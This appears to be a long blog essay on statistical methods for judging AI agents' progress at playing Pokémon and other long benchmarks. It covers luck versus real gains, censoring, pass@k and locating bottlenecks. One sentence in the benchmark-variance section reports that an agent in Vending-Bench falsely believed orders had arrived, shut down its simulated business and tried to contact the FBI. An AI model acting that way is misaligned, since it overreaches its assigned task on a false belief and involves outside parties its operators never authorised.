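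Running two releases on both harnesses gives more information, because it shows whether the new harness helps them equally. Karten, Zhang and colleagues found that the effect can differ widely between models. They ran three sizes of Gemini 3 model on *Emerald*, using their minimal harness and one that rewrites its own prompt, tools and notes during play. The largest model, Pro, reached 98% of the milestones at a median cost of $215 with the minimal harness, and 100% at $130 with the self-rewriting one. The middle model, Flash, gained only three percentage points with the best version of the self-rewriting harness, at a higher cost. The smallest, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal harness but no more than 13% with any version of the self-rewriting one, because it wasn't capable enough to use the extra features and they hindered it.

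When a forecaster can't get all four results, chaining is the next best thing. It uses one release that played on both harnesses to link the older results to the newer ones, much as statisticians join price indices when the basket of goods changes. Take three releases, A, B and C, and count the button presses each needs to win the third badge. **All the numbers in this example are invented.**

| Release | Old harness | New harness |
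|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | — |
| B | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| C | — | 20,000 |

Comparing A's 100,000 with C's 20,000 suggests that the models became five times as fast. But B became 1.5 times as fast just by moving to the new harness. Chaining leaves that gain out by comparing releases only within the same harness:

- From A to B, on the old harness: 100,000 / 60,000 = 1.67
- From B to C, on the new harness: 40,000 / 20,000 = 2
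- From A to C: 1.67 × 2 = 3.33

The models improved by a factor of about 3.3, and the harness accounts for the other factor of 1.5.

This assumes that the new harness would have helped A and C as much as it helped B. Suppose someone runs C on the old harness and it needs 45,000 presses. The gain from A to C on that harness is 100,000 / 45,000, or only 2.2, because the new harness speeds C up by a factor of 2.25, not the assumed 1.5. Both 2.2 and 3.3 are valid measures of progress, but under different conditions, and the forecaster should use the one whose harness is closest to what the question allows.

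Errors also build up as a chain gets longer, because each link depends on how lucky its runs were. A chain also needs the linking release to reach the milestone on both harnesses. Opus 4.6 never finished the game, so it could link results for the third badge but not for beating the Champion.

If no release has played on both the old and new harnesses, the forecaster should mark a break in the series and not calculate a ratio across it. Claude's record needs breaks before at least Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5. The harnesses for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 may be similar enough for the large drop in steps to Victory Road to be informative, though Hershey may have removed some of the aids between those two runs.

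We can't calculate a ratio across a break, but we can still draw some conclusions. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the new zoom tool, so its better vision came from the model. Fable 5 finished *FireRed* with fewer aids than earlier releases had on *Red*, which would normally mean that the model improved by more than the results show. Removing aids can sometimes help, as it did with Flash-Lite, but that seems an unlikely explanation for a model as capable as Fable 5. The change of game is a bigger problem, because nobody has published an Opus 4.7 run on *FireRed* for comparison.

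## Telling real progress from lucky runs

Even when two releases play the same game on the same harness, the newer one can get further by luck, as several of Claude's runs show.

To get through Silph Co., the player needs a card key that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Opus 4.5 often failed to notice items on the ground and treated them as worthless. It spent weeks rechecking the building's floors, and when it did see the key, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. After just over 50,000 steps in the building, when many viewers had given up hope, it picked up the key for no reason they could see. It might have done so on a much earlier trip without being any better at the game.

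Opus 4.7's good luck involved Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave at once. Earlier releases used it when they were confused, and leaving Victory Road this way resets its boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig when its team was full and no member could learn it, and later threw the item away to make room. One viewer thought this was very lucky. Another thought Dig would only have slowed Opus 4.7 down, because it took good notes and could solve the puzzles again quickly. One viewer remembers Opus 4.6 being unlucky in the same cave. It wrote down what a floor switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

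Small differences between runs can grow because an agent's next decision depends on everything it has already written. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two attempts by one model to fix the same software bug, with its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, set to zero. The attempts were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to "search" for a piece of code in one attempt and to "check" the source code in the other. In the first, it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it looked through a whole directory and fixed the bug. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such differences to matter more in longer tasks, but they did not test this.

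### Counting successes

The simplest comparison counts how many runs of each release succeed. Suppose each release gets *n* runs, and the older one always fails while the newer one always succeeds. If the releases were equally good, the *n* successes would be equally likely to be any *n* of the 2*n* runs. Only one of those sets consists entirely of the newer release's runs, so the probability of this result is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* runs from 2*n*. That probability is the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test.

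Even if the older release failed every attempt, its true success rate may be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after *n* failures, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs per release | p-value if all old runs fail and all new runs succeed | Highest plausible success rate after no successes |
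|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.004 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.000005 | 26% |

By this test, a single failure by the older release and a single success by the newer one are no evidence of progress. With three runs each, the p-value just reaches the usual 0.05 threshold if the newer release succeeds every time and the older one fails every time. With five runs each, four successes for the newer release and one for the older give a p-value of 0.10, which misses the threshold.

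Three releases entered Victory Road on the stream, and only Opus 4.7 got out. If all three had been equally likely to be the one that succeeded, the newest would have had a one-in-three chance. Even that figure depends on counting Opus 4.5's run as a full attempt, but it had been in Victory Road for only about two weeks when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Hershey reset the run.

A result with a high p-value can still be useful to a forecaster. A forecaster might start out thinking that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each release, independently. If each release is then run once, and the older one fails while the newer one succeeds, the forecaster's confidence that the newer one is better should rise from 50% to 83%. But much of that update comes from the starting assumption. A forecaster who expected the two releases to be nearly the same would update much less on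 the same results.

The same bound implies that a release that succeeds in its only run could have a true success rate as low as 5%. Opus 4.7's win proves that it can finish *Pokémon Red*, but is weak evidence of how often it would.

### Comparing waiting times

Step counts contain more information than successes and failures. In the simplest model of being stuck, the agent has the same small chance of getting past the obstacle at every step, however long it has been there. The time it takes then follows an exponential distribution. Opus 4.5's search for the card key looked roughly like this, since it seemed no better informed on later trips than on earlier ones.

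Suppose two releases are equally good at an obstacle, with the same chance λ of passing it per step. The newer one passes at time *t* with probability density λe^(−λt), and the older one is still stuck at time *rt* with probability e^(−λrt). Multiplying these and adding up over all values of *t* gives

P(the newer release is at least *r* times as fast) = 1/(1 + *r*).

Luck alone would produce at least a twofold gain 33% of the time, and at least a tenfold gain 9% of the time. The probability falls below 5% only for gains of more than nineteenfold. These probabilities assume that the forecaster named in advance which release should be faster, and they double if the forecaster did not.

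Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar mansion in Pokémon. Opus 4.6 took about 30,000 steps to play the whole game up to Victory Road, so it was at least 3.7 times as fast in the mansion. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would still appear by chance up to 21% of the time.

A gain across several obstacles is stronger evidence of progress than a gain at one, because bad luck at one obstacle tends to offset good luck at another. The next table gives the chance that two equally good releases differ by a given factor in total steps, assuming the obstacles are equally hard and independent.

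| Gain in total steps | One obstacle | Five obstacles | Ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| 3 times | 25% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 10 times | 9% | 0.06% | Under 0.001% |

Obstacles are rarely equally hard, and a few can account for most of a run's steps. Silph Co. and the mansion took 162,000 of the roughly 230,000 steps in the Opus 4.5 run. Opus 4.6 was at least 5.4 times as fast on the pair. If the two obstacles were equally hard, luck alone would produce a gain that large at most 7% of the time. But these are the two places where Opus 4.5 did worst, chosen after the fact, and almost any later run would have looked better there. With ten independent obstacles and no real progress, the chance of a tenfold gain on at least one is 61%. The forecaster should therefore choose the obstacles before looking at the times, or use all of them.

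Obstacles in one run aren't fully independent either. A bad note can mislead the agent in several places, a strong team helps in every battle, and an agent that has thrown away Dig can't use it in any cave. Opus 4.5 also left an item behind in the Safari Zone and had to go back for it much later, probably because of the same disregard for items that delayed it in Silph Co. Both delays are evidence about the release if that disregard was typical of Opus 4.5, but they amount to one piece of bad luck if it came from something the model happened to write early in the run. A second run would help show which explanation is right.

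The exponential model can also mislead. Every maze takes some minimum number of steps, so times vary less than the model assumes and large gains are less likely to be luck. But an agent that fills its notes with false conclusions can become less likely to escape the longer it stays. Its times then vary more than the model assumes, and luck can produce larger gaps.

In *SpeedrunBench*, Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026) had several models play *Pokémon Blue* to the first badge on the same harness, and they report one time for each model that earned it. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames of game time, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

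Opus 5 was 1.8 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol and 3 times as fast as Grok 4.6. If the time to reach the badge followed a single exponential distribution, Opus 5 would lead equally good models by at least these margins 36% and 25% of the time. The route has 13 milestones, though, and if each took an independent, exponentially distributed time with the same average, those chances would fall to about 8% and 0.4%. The lead over Grok 4.6 is probably real, but the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain, especially since nobody predicted beforehand that Opus 5 would win.

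### Runs that stop early

Many of Claude's runs ended before the model got past the obstacle it was on. Opus 4.6 was still in Victory Road when Opus 4.7 replaced it. Such a run is censored, which means we know how long the model had been stuck but not how much longer it would have taken.

Leaving out censored runs makes an obstacle look easier than it is, because slow runs are the most likely to stop before passing it. Counting a censored run as a pass at the time it stopped has the same effect. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both errors. Each time a run passes the obstacle, the estimate multiplies the share still stuck by the fraction of the remaining runs that didn't pass at that time. A censored run counts as remaining until it stops.

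Take six runs of one release at one obstacle. **The numbers are invented.**

| Steps at the obstacle | What happened | Runs remaining just before | Estimated share still stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Passed | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20,000 | Passed | 5 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 25,000 | Stopped | 4 | 67% |
| 40,000 | Passed | 3 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 50,000 | Stopped | 2 | 44% |
| 80,000 | Passed | 1 | 0% |

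The estimated median is 40,000 steps, when the share of runs still stuck first falls below half. Dropping the two stopped runs would have lowered the estimate to 30,000.

Under the exponential model, the six runs' average wait is the 225,000 steps they spent at the obstacle divided by the four times they passed it, or about 56,000 steps. Counting only the four successful runs would give 37,500. A single censored run also gives a lower bound, since the true average is unlikely to be less than about a third of the time the run spent stuck. If a model has been stuck for 30,000 steps, we can reject an average wait below 10,000 but not one of 15,000.

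All of this assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how likely it was to succeed soon. That is roughly true when Hershey resets a run because Anthropic has released a new model, since the release date doesn't depend on whether Claude is about to find a key.

By contrast, abandoning a run because it looks hopeless makes the Kaplan–Meier estimate too optimistic, because the estimate treats that run as if it had the same prospects as the runs that continued. The 3.7 Sonnet run described in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?*, which failed because Claude never talked to Bill, seems to have ended this way. If both stopped runs in the table were hopeless, two of the six would never have passed, yet the estimated share still stuck falls to zero at 80,000 steps.

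Observers can also wrongly judge a run hopeless. Viewers were pessimistic about Opus 4.5 getting through the Silph Co. building, but it did. If Hershey had shared their pessimism and stopped the run, the record would have wrongly suggested that the model could not get through. A rule chosen in advance, such as stopping every run after 50,000 steps at one obstacle, avoids this bias. When someone has already abandoned a run, a forecaster can calculate the estimate twice, first treating the run as ordinary censoring and then assuming it would never have passed the obstacle.

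Time limits can also distort a benchmark's average scores. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had 5, 10 or 20 minutes for each scientific task, and runs that did not submit an answer in time received no score. An average over the scored runs can therefore favour an agent that finishes only when the run is going well.

### The best of several attempts

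Reporting only the best of several runs makes a model look more reliable than it is. If a model has a 20% chance of finishing the game, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, while the chance of five successes is 0.03%. Reporting only the fastest run also makes the model look faster than it is. If completion times follow an exponential distribution, the fastest of five runs takes on average a fifth of the model's average time.

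Anthropic did not say how many attempts Fable 5 made for its *FireRed* video. The number matters because a success on the only attempt would suggest a fairly capable player, but if it was the only success in twenty attempts, a forecaster should expect the next run to fail.

Researchers use two measures to make the difference visible. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a model has solved a task in *c* of *m* runs, the estimates are

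pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For a benchmark, these values are averaged over the tasks. With three successes in ten runs, for example, pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, while pass^5 is zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If every attempt had an independent 34.4% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. So the model could reliably solve some tasks and almost never solve others, and luck mattered mainly for the tasks in between.

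The measure a forecaster needs depends on the question. "Will any Claude release finish the game by December?" is about the best of several attempts. If four more releases each get one independent run with a 20% chance of success, there is a 59% chance that at least one finishes, even if the models don't improve. Forecasting whether one particular release will finish in its next run requires the single-attempt success rate.

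### How much agents vary

Claude's record has too few repeated runs to show how much luck usually matters. Studies of other agents give a better idea, although most of their tasks are much shorter than a Pokémon game.

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three coding models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. They used two harnesses and two temperature settings and ran every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. A new release that scores two or three points higher than the last in a single run may therefore be no better.

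Those differences are small because each score averages over 500 tasks, so most of the good and bad luck cancels out. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one configuration of the model GLM-5.1 produced overall scores with a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. But of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. A forecast about finishing one game is about an individual result, which can change from run to run even when the overall score is stable.

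An agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70.

The older *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is closer to Pokémon because its agents had to run a simulated vending-machine business for months of game time. Each model got five runs, each starting with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, far ahead of o3-mini's $907, but it made money in only three runs, while o3-mini did so in four. In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson point out that the worst of a model's five runs isn't comparable with their human result of $844, which came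 from one person playing once.

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark that includes *Pokémon Red*, gave each model three trials of the game. Claude 3.7 scored 63.9 with a standard deviation of 9.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 with a standard deviation of zero. Gemini would not necessarily get that score every time, because three identical results are consistent with a chance as low as 37% of getting it in any one trial.

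Other studies estimate how much of the variation in results comes from luck and how much from real differences. For *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions 64 times. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test for general assistants, about 70% of the variation in GPT-4o's results came from repeating the same question and the rest from differences between questions. For GPT-5, repetition accounted for about 37%. Wiedmann and colleagues collected more than 18,000 attempts at four scientific tasks, varying the model, the time limit, and the instructions. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same setup.

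Mustahsan and colleagues seem too strict in arguing that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if consistency improves as well. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 37.6 percentage points on the hardest level, and with 64 trials of each question, luck in individual trials could hardly explain such a gain, whether or not consistency improved.

Repeated runs may still be necessary with newer models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Newer models were considerably more accurate but only slightly more consistent from one run to the next, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones.

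In contrast, *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found little variation when GPT-6 Astra performed 50 computer tasks five times, with a score of 90.8% and a spread of 1.8 points. This is partly because the score was so high. If a task's chance of success is *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest when *p* is 50% and shrinks as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. Luck therefore affects results most when a release is just becoming able to do a task, which is also when a forecaster most wants to know whether it can.

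### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed to detect an improvement in a benchmark score depends on the size of the improvement, δ, and the standard deviation between runs, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each release needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical σ of 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per release, and a one-point improvement takes 36.

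Waiting times at a single obstacle vary much more. If they follow an exponential distribution, a similar calculation shows that detecting a doubling of speed would take about 33 runs per release, while detecting a tenfold gain would take only four. At the rough cost of $8,500 estimated earlier for a run as long as Opus 4.5's, 33 runs would cost about $280,000, which is probably why Hershey's stream doesn't do this.

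A tester with a fixed budget also has to choose between more tasks and more repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues show that more tasks are better for estimating average performance across a whole field. With 400 attempts and typical variation, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks run 40 times each. But for predicting whether a release will finish *Pokémon Red*, repeating the relevant part of *Red* is more useful, because results from 90 other games are little help in estimating its chances of getting through Victory Road.

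Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is an example of a long game benchmark with repeated runs. Models play the first five days of a little-known board game and can reach up to 21 objectives. Each run consists of ten playthroughs. The model uses the first eight to learn and take notes, and its score is the better of the last two. Epoch normally does five runs per model and publishes 90% confidence intervals. The first version used only one to three runs per model and had no error bars.

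The model carries its notes from one playthrough to the next within a run, so five runs with 50 playthroughs in total give only five independent results. A confidence interval that treats all 50 as independent would be much too narrow.

Epoch's scoring also favours players whose scores vary more, because it takes the better of two scored playthroughs. If the playthroughs are independent and roughly normally distributed, this adds about 0.56 standard deviations to the expected score. Epoch applies the same rule to human players, which makes the comparison fairer, but models still gain more if their scores vary more than humans' do. Epoch excluded two of its 15 human participants because they dropped out, so the human average may be too high if they left because they were doing badly.

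Comparing releases could make progress look slightly slower than it was, because some older models had two chances at a good result and newer ones had one. For a time, Epoch tried two settings for how much text a model could hold before summarizing it, and kept the better result. It stopped doing this in September 2026 but left the older scores in place.

### When each release gets one run

A forecaster who can't pay for repeated full games can still repeat parts of them. They could give each release five attempts from the saved game at Victory Road suggested earlier, each with a limit of 5,000 steps. At the 3.7 cents per turn that Hu paid on his own harness, this would cost at most $925 per release. Because the limit is chosen in advance, censoring the attempts that reach it wouldn't bias the estimate. All attempts should start with the same notes, and the results would apply only to players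 who arrive with a similar team.

Even smaller tests can isolate one skill. Someone could show Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 the same 50 screenshots and ask them to point out the floor switches. Only the screenshots that just one release gets right help to compare them. If Opus 4.7 alone were right on eight and Opus 4.6 alone on two, the one-sided p-value would be 0.055. A much larger gap would be good evidence that Opus 4.7's success in Victory Road was not just luck, even though it finished the game only once.

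If only full runs are available, the forecaster should list the obstacles in advance, record the time spent at each, and check whether one of them accounts for most of the gain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one agent led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks but by 0.300 on a single task. Recalculating the gain without the most favourable obstacle is a quick way to find such cases.

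Single-run times also need wide error bars before anyone fits a curve to them. If the time to clear one obstacle is exponentially distributed, one standard deviation on the log scale is a factor of about 3.6 in either direction, so a run that took 50,000 steps could easily have taken 14,000 or 180,000. For the total time over ten equally hard, independent obstacles, the factor is about 1.4, so a run that took 50,000 steps would more typically have taken between 36,000 and 69,000.

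## Finding what holds the agent back

Claude's progress in *Pokémon Red* has been uneven, even after allowing for luck. From May to September 2025, none of four successive releases got past the third badge. Opus 4.5 then won five more in one run. Opus 4.6 added no badges but was several times as fast, and Opus 4.7 finished the game. Steady improvement across a model family can still produce this pattern, because a player has to get through the game's obstacles one after another.

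### Obstacles in sequence

Suppose a task has *n* required obstacles, a failure at any of them ends the attempt, and the agent passes each with independent chance *p*. Its chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ, and the average number of obstacles it passes is *p*(1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*). With 20 obstacles, this gives:

| Chance at each obstacle | Chance of passing all 20 | Average number passed |
|---|---|---|
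| 80% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 18.0 |

Raising the agent's success rate per step from 80% to 90% doubles the average distance it gets but leaves it very unlikely to finish. A smaller increase, from 95% to 99%, more than doubles its chance of finishing. A forecaster who recorded only finishes would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

A failure in Pokémon seldom ends the run, because a player whose team faints goes back to a Pokémon Center and tries again. Time is the limit, and the expected total is the sum of the expected times at each obstacle, so the slowest obstacles account for most of the total. Silph Co. and the Cinnabar mansion took about 162,000 of the roughly 230,000 steps in Opus 4.5's run, or 70%. If the model had been ten times as fast everywhere else, the run would still have taken about 169,000 steps. In general, if an obstacle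 takes a share *s* of the time and the agent becomes *k* times as fast there, the whole run becomes 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast, and this speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*).

The early part of that run was lopsided too. The agent spent about 17,000 of its 29,000 steps before Silph Co. at two spots in Celadon City: the tree in front of Erika's Gym and one set of arrows in the Rocket Hideout.

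A bottleneck for one model can nearly disappear in a later one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, or about 19,500 steps at the stream's pace in March 2025, while Opus 4.5 needed about 1,000 steps. A forecaster who had correctly identified Mt. Moon as the bottleneck that spring would still have had to work out what would hold the agent back next.

### The plateau before Opus 4.5

A hard obstacle can also hide steady progress. Suppose the first release needs 400,000 steps on average to pass an obstacle, and each new release halves that number. If every run stops after 50,000 steps at the obstacle, and the number of steps needed to pass it is exponentially distributed, the first five releases have a 12%, 22%, 39%, 63% and 86% chance of passing it. With one run per release, there is a 42% chance that the first three all fail, and the chart of furthest milestones would then show no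 progress.

The real plateau looked much like this, with the Rocket Hideout and Erika's Gym as the hard obstacles. Sonnet 4.5, the last release before the breakthrough, even looked like a step back. A reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* who asked for an update on it was told that it was doing worse than Opus 4.1.

Opus 4.5 had better vision, kept better notes and noticed more often that it was repeating itself, but it barely got through Celadon. At the gym, it walked past the tree it had to cut while looking for an open path, and noticed the tree minutes later on the way back. In the Rocket Hideout, it stood beside the two arrows that led onward dozens of times, but viewers counted fewer than five times when it seemed to notice them. Changes to the harness also helped. After that, the obstacles to the next five badges took a long time but were passable, so a modest gain in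 ability raised the badge count from three to eight.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers have argued about a similar pattern in language models generally. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until performance jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

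Another of their cases resembles the argument over Pokémon. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suspected its architecture or training objective and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance mainly because it was much larger, without any significant change of architecture.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, if a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with chance *p*, it gets the whole answer right with chance *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the share of exactly correct answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers gave credit for partly correct sums, performance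 improved gradually as models got larger.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, warning that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual gains look like a jump. On six tasks, they found that cross-entropy loss, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right answer, improved among small models whose accuracy stayed flat. But they thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. They also couldn't use the smooth measure to predict the model size at which the jump would come.

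Later evidence partly supports each view. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on the same data with different random seeds can show either a sudden jump in performance as size increases or steady improvement. Each model either had a skill or didn't, but the chance of acquiring it rose gradually with size. The experiments used toy models and partly reinitialized language models because training many large ones costs too much. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites two models that predicted text equally well but performed very differently on later tasks, so a smooth measure can miss a real difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

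A Pokémon forecaster doesn't have to settle this. "Will Claude finish the game?" resolves on an abrupt measure whichever side is right, so a finer measure that moves earlier would help. The number of steps to the third badge fell during the plateau, which was a sign that the models were improving, but it didn't show whether the next release would recognize a tree it had to cut. The forecaster needs to diagnose what is holding the agent back in order to choose a measure that tracks the ability that matters at the bottleneck.

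### Planning as a diagnosis

In March 2025, Bradshaw diagnosed Claude with poor executive function. He argued by elimination, since Claude still failed after it got a better memory. The third public run had a new memory system, with short-term and long-term files that Claude could edit and archive. The friend he quotes thought that this improved navigation and made the lack of planning more obvious. Claude could train its team or move forward, but not both at once, and it didn't change its goal when the team was too hurt to go on.

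Readers divided the problem differently. Sam Marks wanted to separate memory, vision and executive function, and guessed that Claude's executive function might be as good as a human's but that its visual memory was worse than a six-year-old's. A commenter called Dana thought Claude planned fairly well from a clean context but got overwhelmed as the context filled up.

According to MrCheeze, who watched the stream closely, Claude falsely believed that it could reach the next city without crossing the Mt. Moon cave, because the game uses the name Route 4 for the road on both sides of the mountain. Whenever Claude wandered into the cave and made progress, it deliberately let its team faint to get back outside. This was planning of a sort, and Claude followed the plan faithfully. It escaped the loop after the critic model pointed it out.

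A later post, *On getting unstuck*, includes a similar explanation generated by Opus 4.7, that false beliefs written into notes were the common theme in Claude's troubles. A model's explanation of earlier models' behaviour is weak evidence, but Hu saw the same failure in one of his early runs, when a small local model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and then relied on that line for more than 1,800 turns. He changed the prompt to say that notes are past guesses.

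These diagnoses lead to different forecasts. A release with better image training could fix a vision problem within months, but a planning problem could take much longer if it needed a new method. Knowing only whether a run succeeded doesn't show which diagnosis is right. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about agent tests in general.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes one way to separate bad plans from bad execution: replacing the part of the system that carries out plans. This raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Execution therefore accounted for much of the failure on the household tasks but little of it on the bugs.

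Bradshaw's diagnosis was reasonable as a general claim. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 agent runs and found that as tasks got longer, the main bottlenecks became forgetting and planning errors, especially errors in breaking a goal into parts. This does not settle whether the diagnosis was right about *Pokémon Red*.

### Supplying the missing ability

The most direct test of a diagnosis is to give the agent the ability it supposedly lacks and see how much it improves. *Research Notes*, an April 2025 post by an anonymous hobbyist, describes an informal version of this test. The hobbyist ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on nearly the same harness and added aids one after another.

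| Aid | Ability it supplies | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent labels on map squares | Memory for places | Small gain; a wrong label could mislead the model for hundreds of actions |
| Marks on squares already visited | Memory for where it has been | Slight gain; more in Viridian Forest, once the prompt mentioned depth-first search |
| Colours for passable and impassable squares | Vision | Necessary for even vaguely competent navigation; some mistakes remained |
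| A second model giving hints | Noticing that it is stuck | Helped more than it hurt; sometimes repeated a false belief |
| Text maps | Spatial reasoning | No help, probably harm, even with exact data from the game's memory |

The hobbyist concluded that memory was a smaller problem than vision, spatial reasoning or what the post calls a grasp on reality. Even with the colours, the models tried to walk through walls. The post says that poor vision had "almost certainly" killed the public run then in progress, because Claude couldn't tell a tree it could cut from the trees around it. The Gemini Plays Pokémon harness read those trees from the game's memory and labelled them for Gemini, which got further. This fits the diagnosis, though Gemini also remembered more of the walkthrough, which may also have helped.

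The failure of the text maps is harder to interpret. The models may not have needed a map, but more likely they couldn't use one in that form. When an aid doesn't help, we can rule out the suspected weakness only if the agent was able to use the aid. Success can also mislead, because many aids provide more than one kind of help. When Claude gets a hint that it is going in circles, it learns that it is stuck and may also learn where to go.

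These are also one person's impressions from a few runs, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps. A proper test would start several runs with the aid and several without it, all from the same saved game, and compare the times as in the previous section.

The formula for the speed of a whole run can be used to check claims about aids. Bradshaw's friend guessed that a person giving Claude some guidance once an hour would have got it ten times further. Nobody seems to have tried this. If "further" means faster, the claim is much stronger than it sounds, because the hints would have to remove 90% of the time. The second run lasted 35,000 steps, or about 140 hours at the stream's pace, and Mt. Moon took 78 of those hours. Skipping the cave would have made the run only 2.3 times as fast, so the hints would also have had to cut the other 62 hours to 14. That is possible, since the run ended with Claude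 circling the same buildings because it hadn't talked to Bill.

### The switches in Victory Road

The last obstacle seemed to confirm that vision was holding the agent back. Opus 4.6 solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. Later puzzles had more squares to try, and it became uncertain whether there was a switch at all. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game.

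One close viewer interprets the same events differently. In this account, Opus 4.6 could distinguish the switch from the surrounding floor and wrote down guesses about what it was. Often it took the switch for an item and ignored it, as it did most items, and at other times it called it floor decoration. Occasionally it suggested that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It rarely considered finding the odd-looking tile before moving the boulder, and when it did, a ladder or something else would distract it.

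The viewer points out that a child in the 1990s wouldn't have known what a switch looked like either, but would have remembered what items look like and tried the one walkable tile that stood out. The viewer therefore blames the agent's reasoning and, to some extent, its visual memory.

The best evidence for this reading is that Opus 4.6 solved some puzzles on purpose, which it couldn't have done if it had never seen the switches. But that account comes from memory of a stream that ran for months, and nobody has published a count of how often it happened. The timing also suggests that vision was the obstacle, since Opus 4.7, the first release to see the switches reliably, was the one that got past the puzzles. But Opus 4.7 had other advantages: it dropped failing approaches sooner, could store screenshots, and had thrown away Dig.

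Opus 4.7 also needed more than the switch's location to solve one puzzle. It had the location in both its notes and its screenshots, but took nearly a day to figure out that it should keep pushing the boulder left.

The two readings can be reconciled. A model that often misidentifies objects has some reason to distrust an odd tile, and seeing the switch clearly reduces the reasoning the puzzle requires. Either better vision or better reasoning might therefore have been enough for Opus 4.6, which raises the odds that the next release would get past the obstacle. If that release had a 30% chance of improving vision enough and, independently, a 30% chance of improving reasoning enough, its chance of success was 51%.

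Someone with access to Opus 4.6 could still test the two readings. The screenshot quiz suggested earlier would show whether the model can find the switches when asked, but not whether it looks for them while playing. Giving the model a different aid in each run from a saved game in Victory Road would show more.

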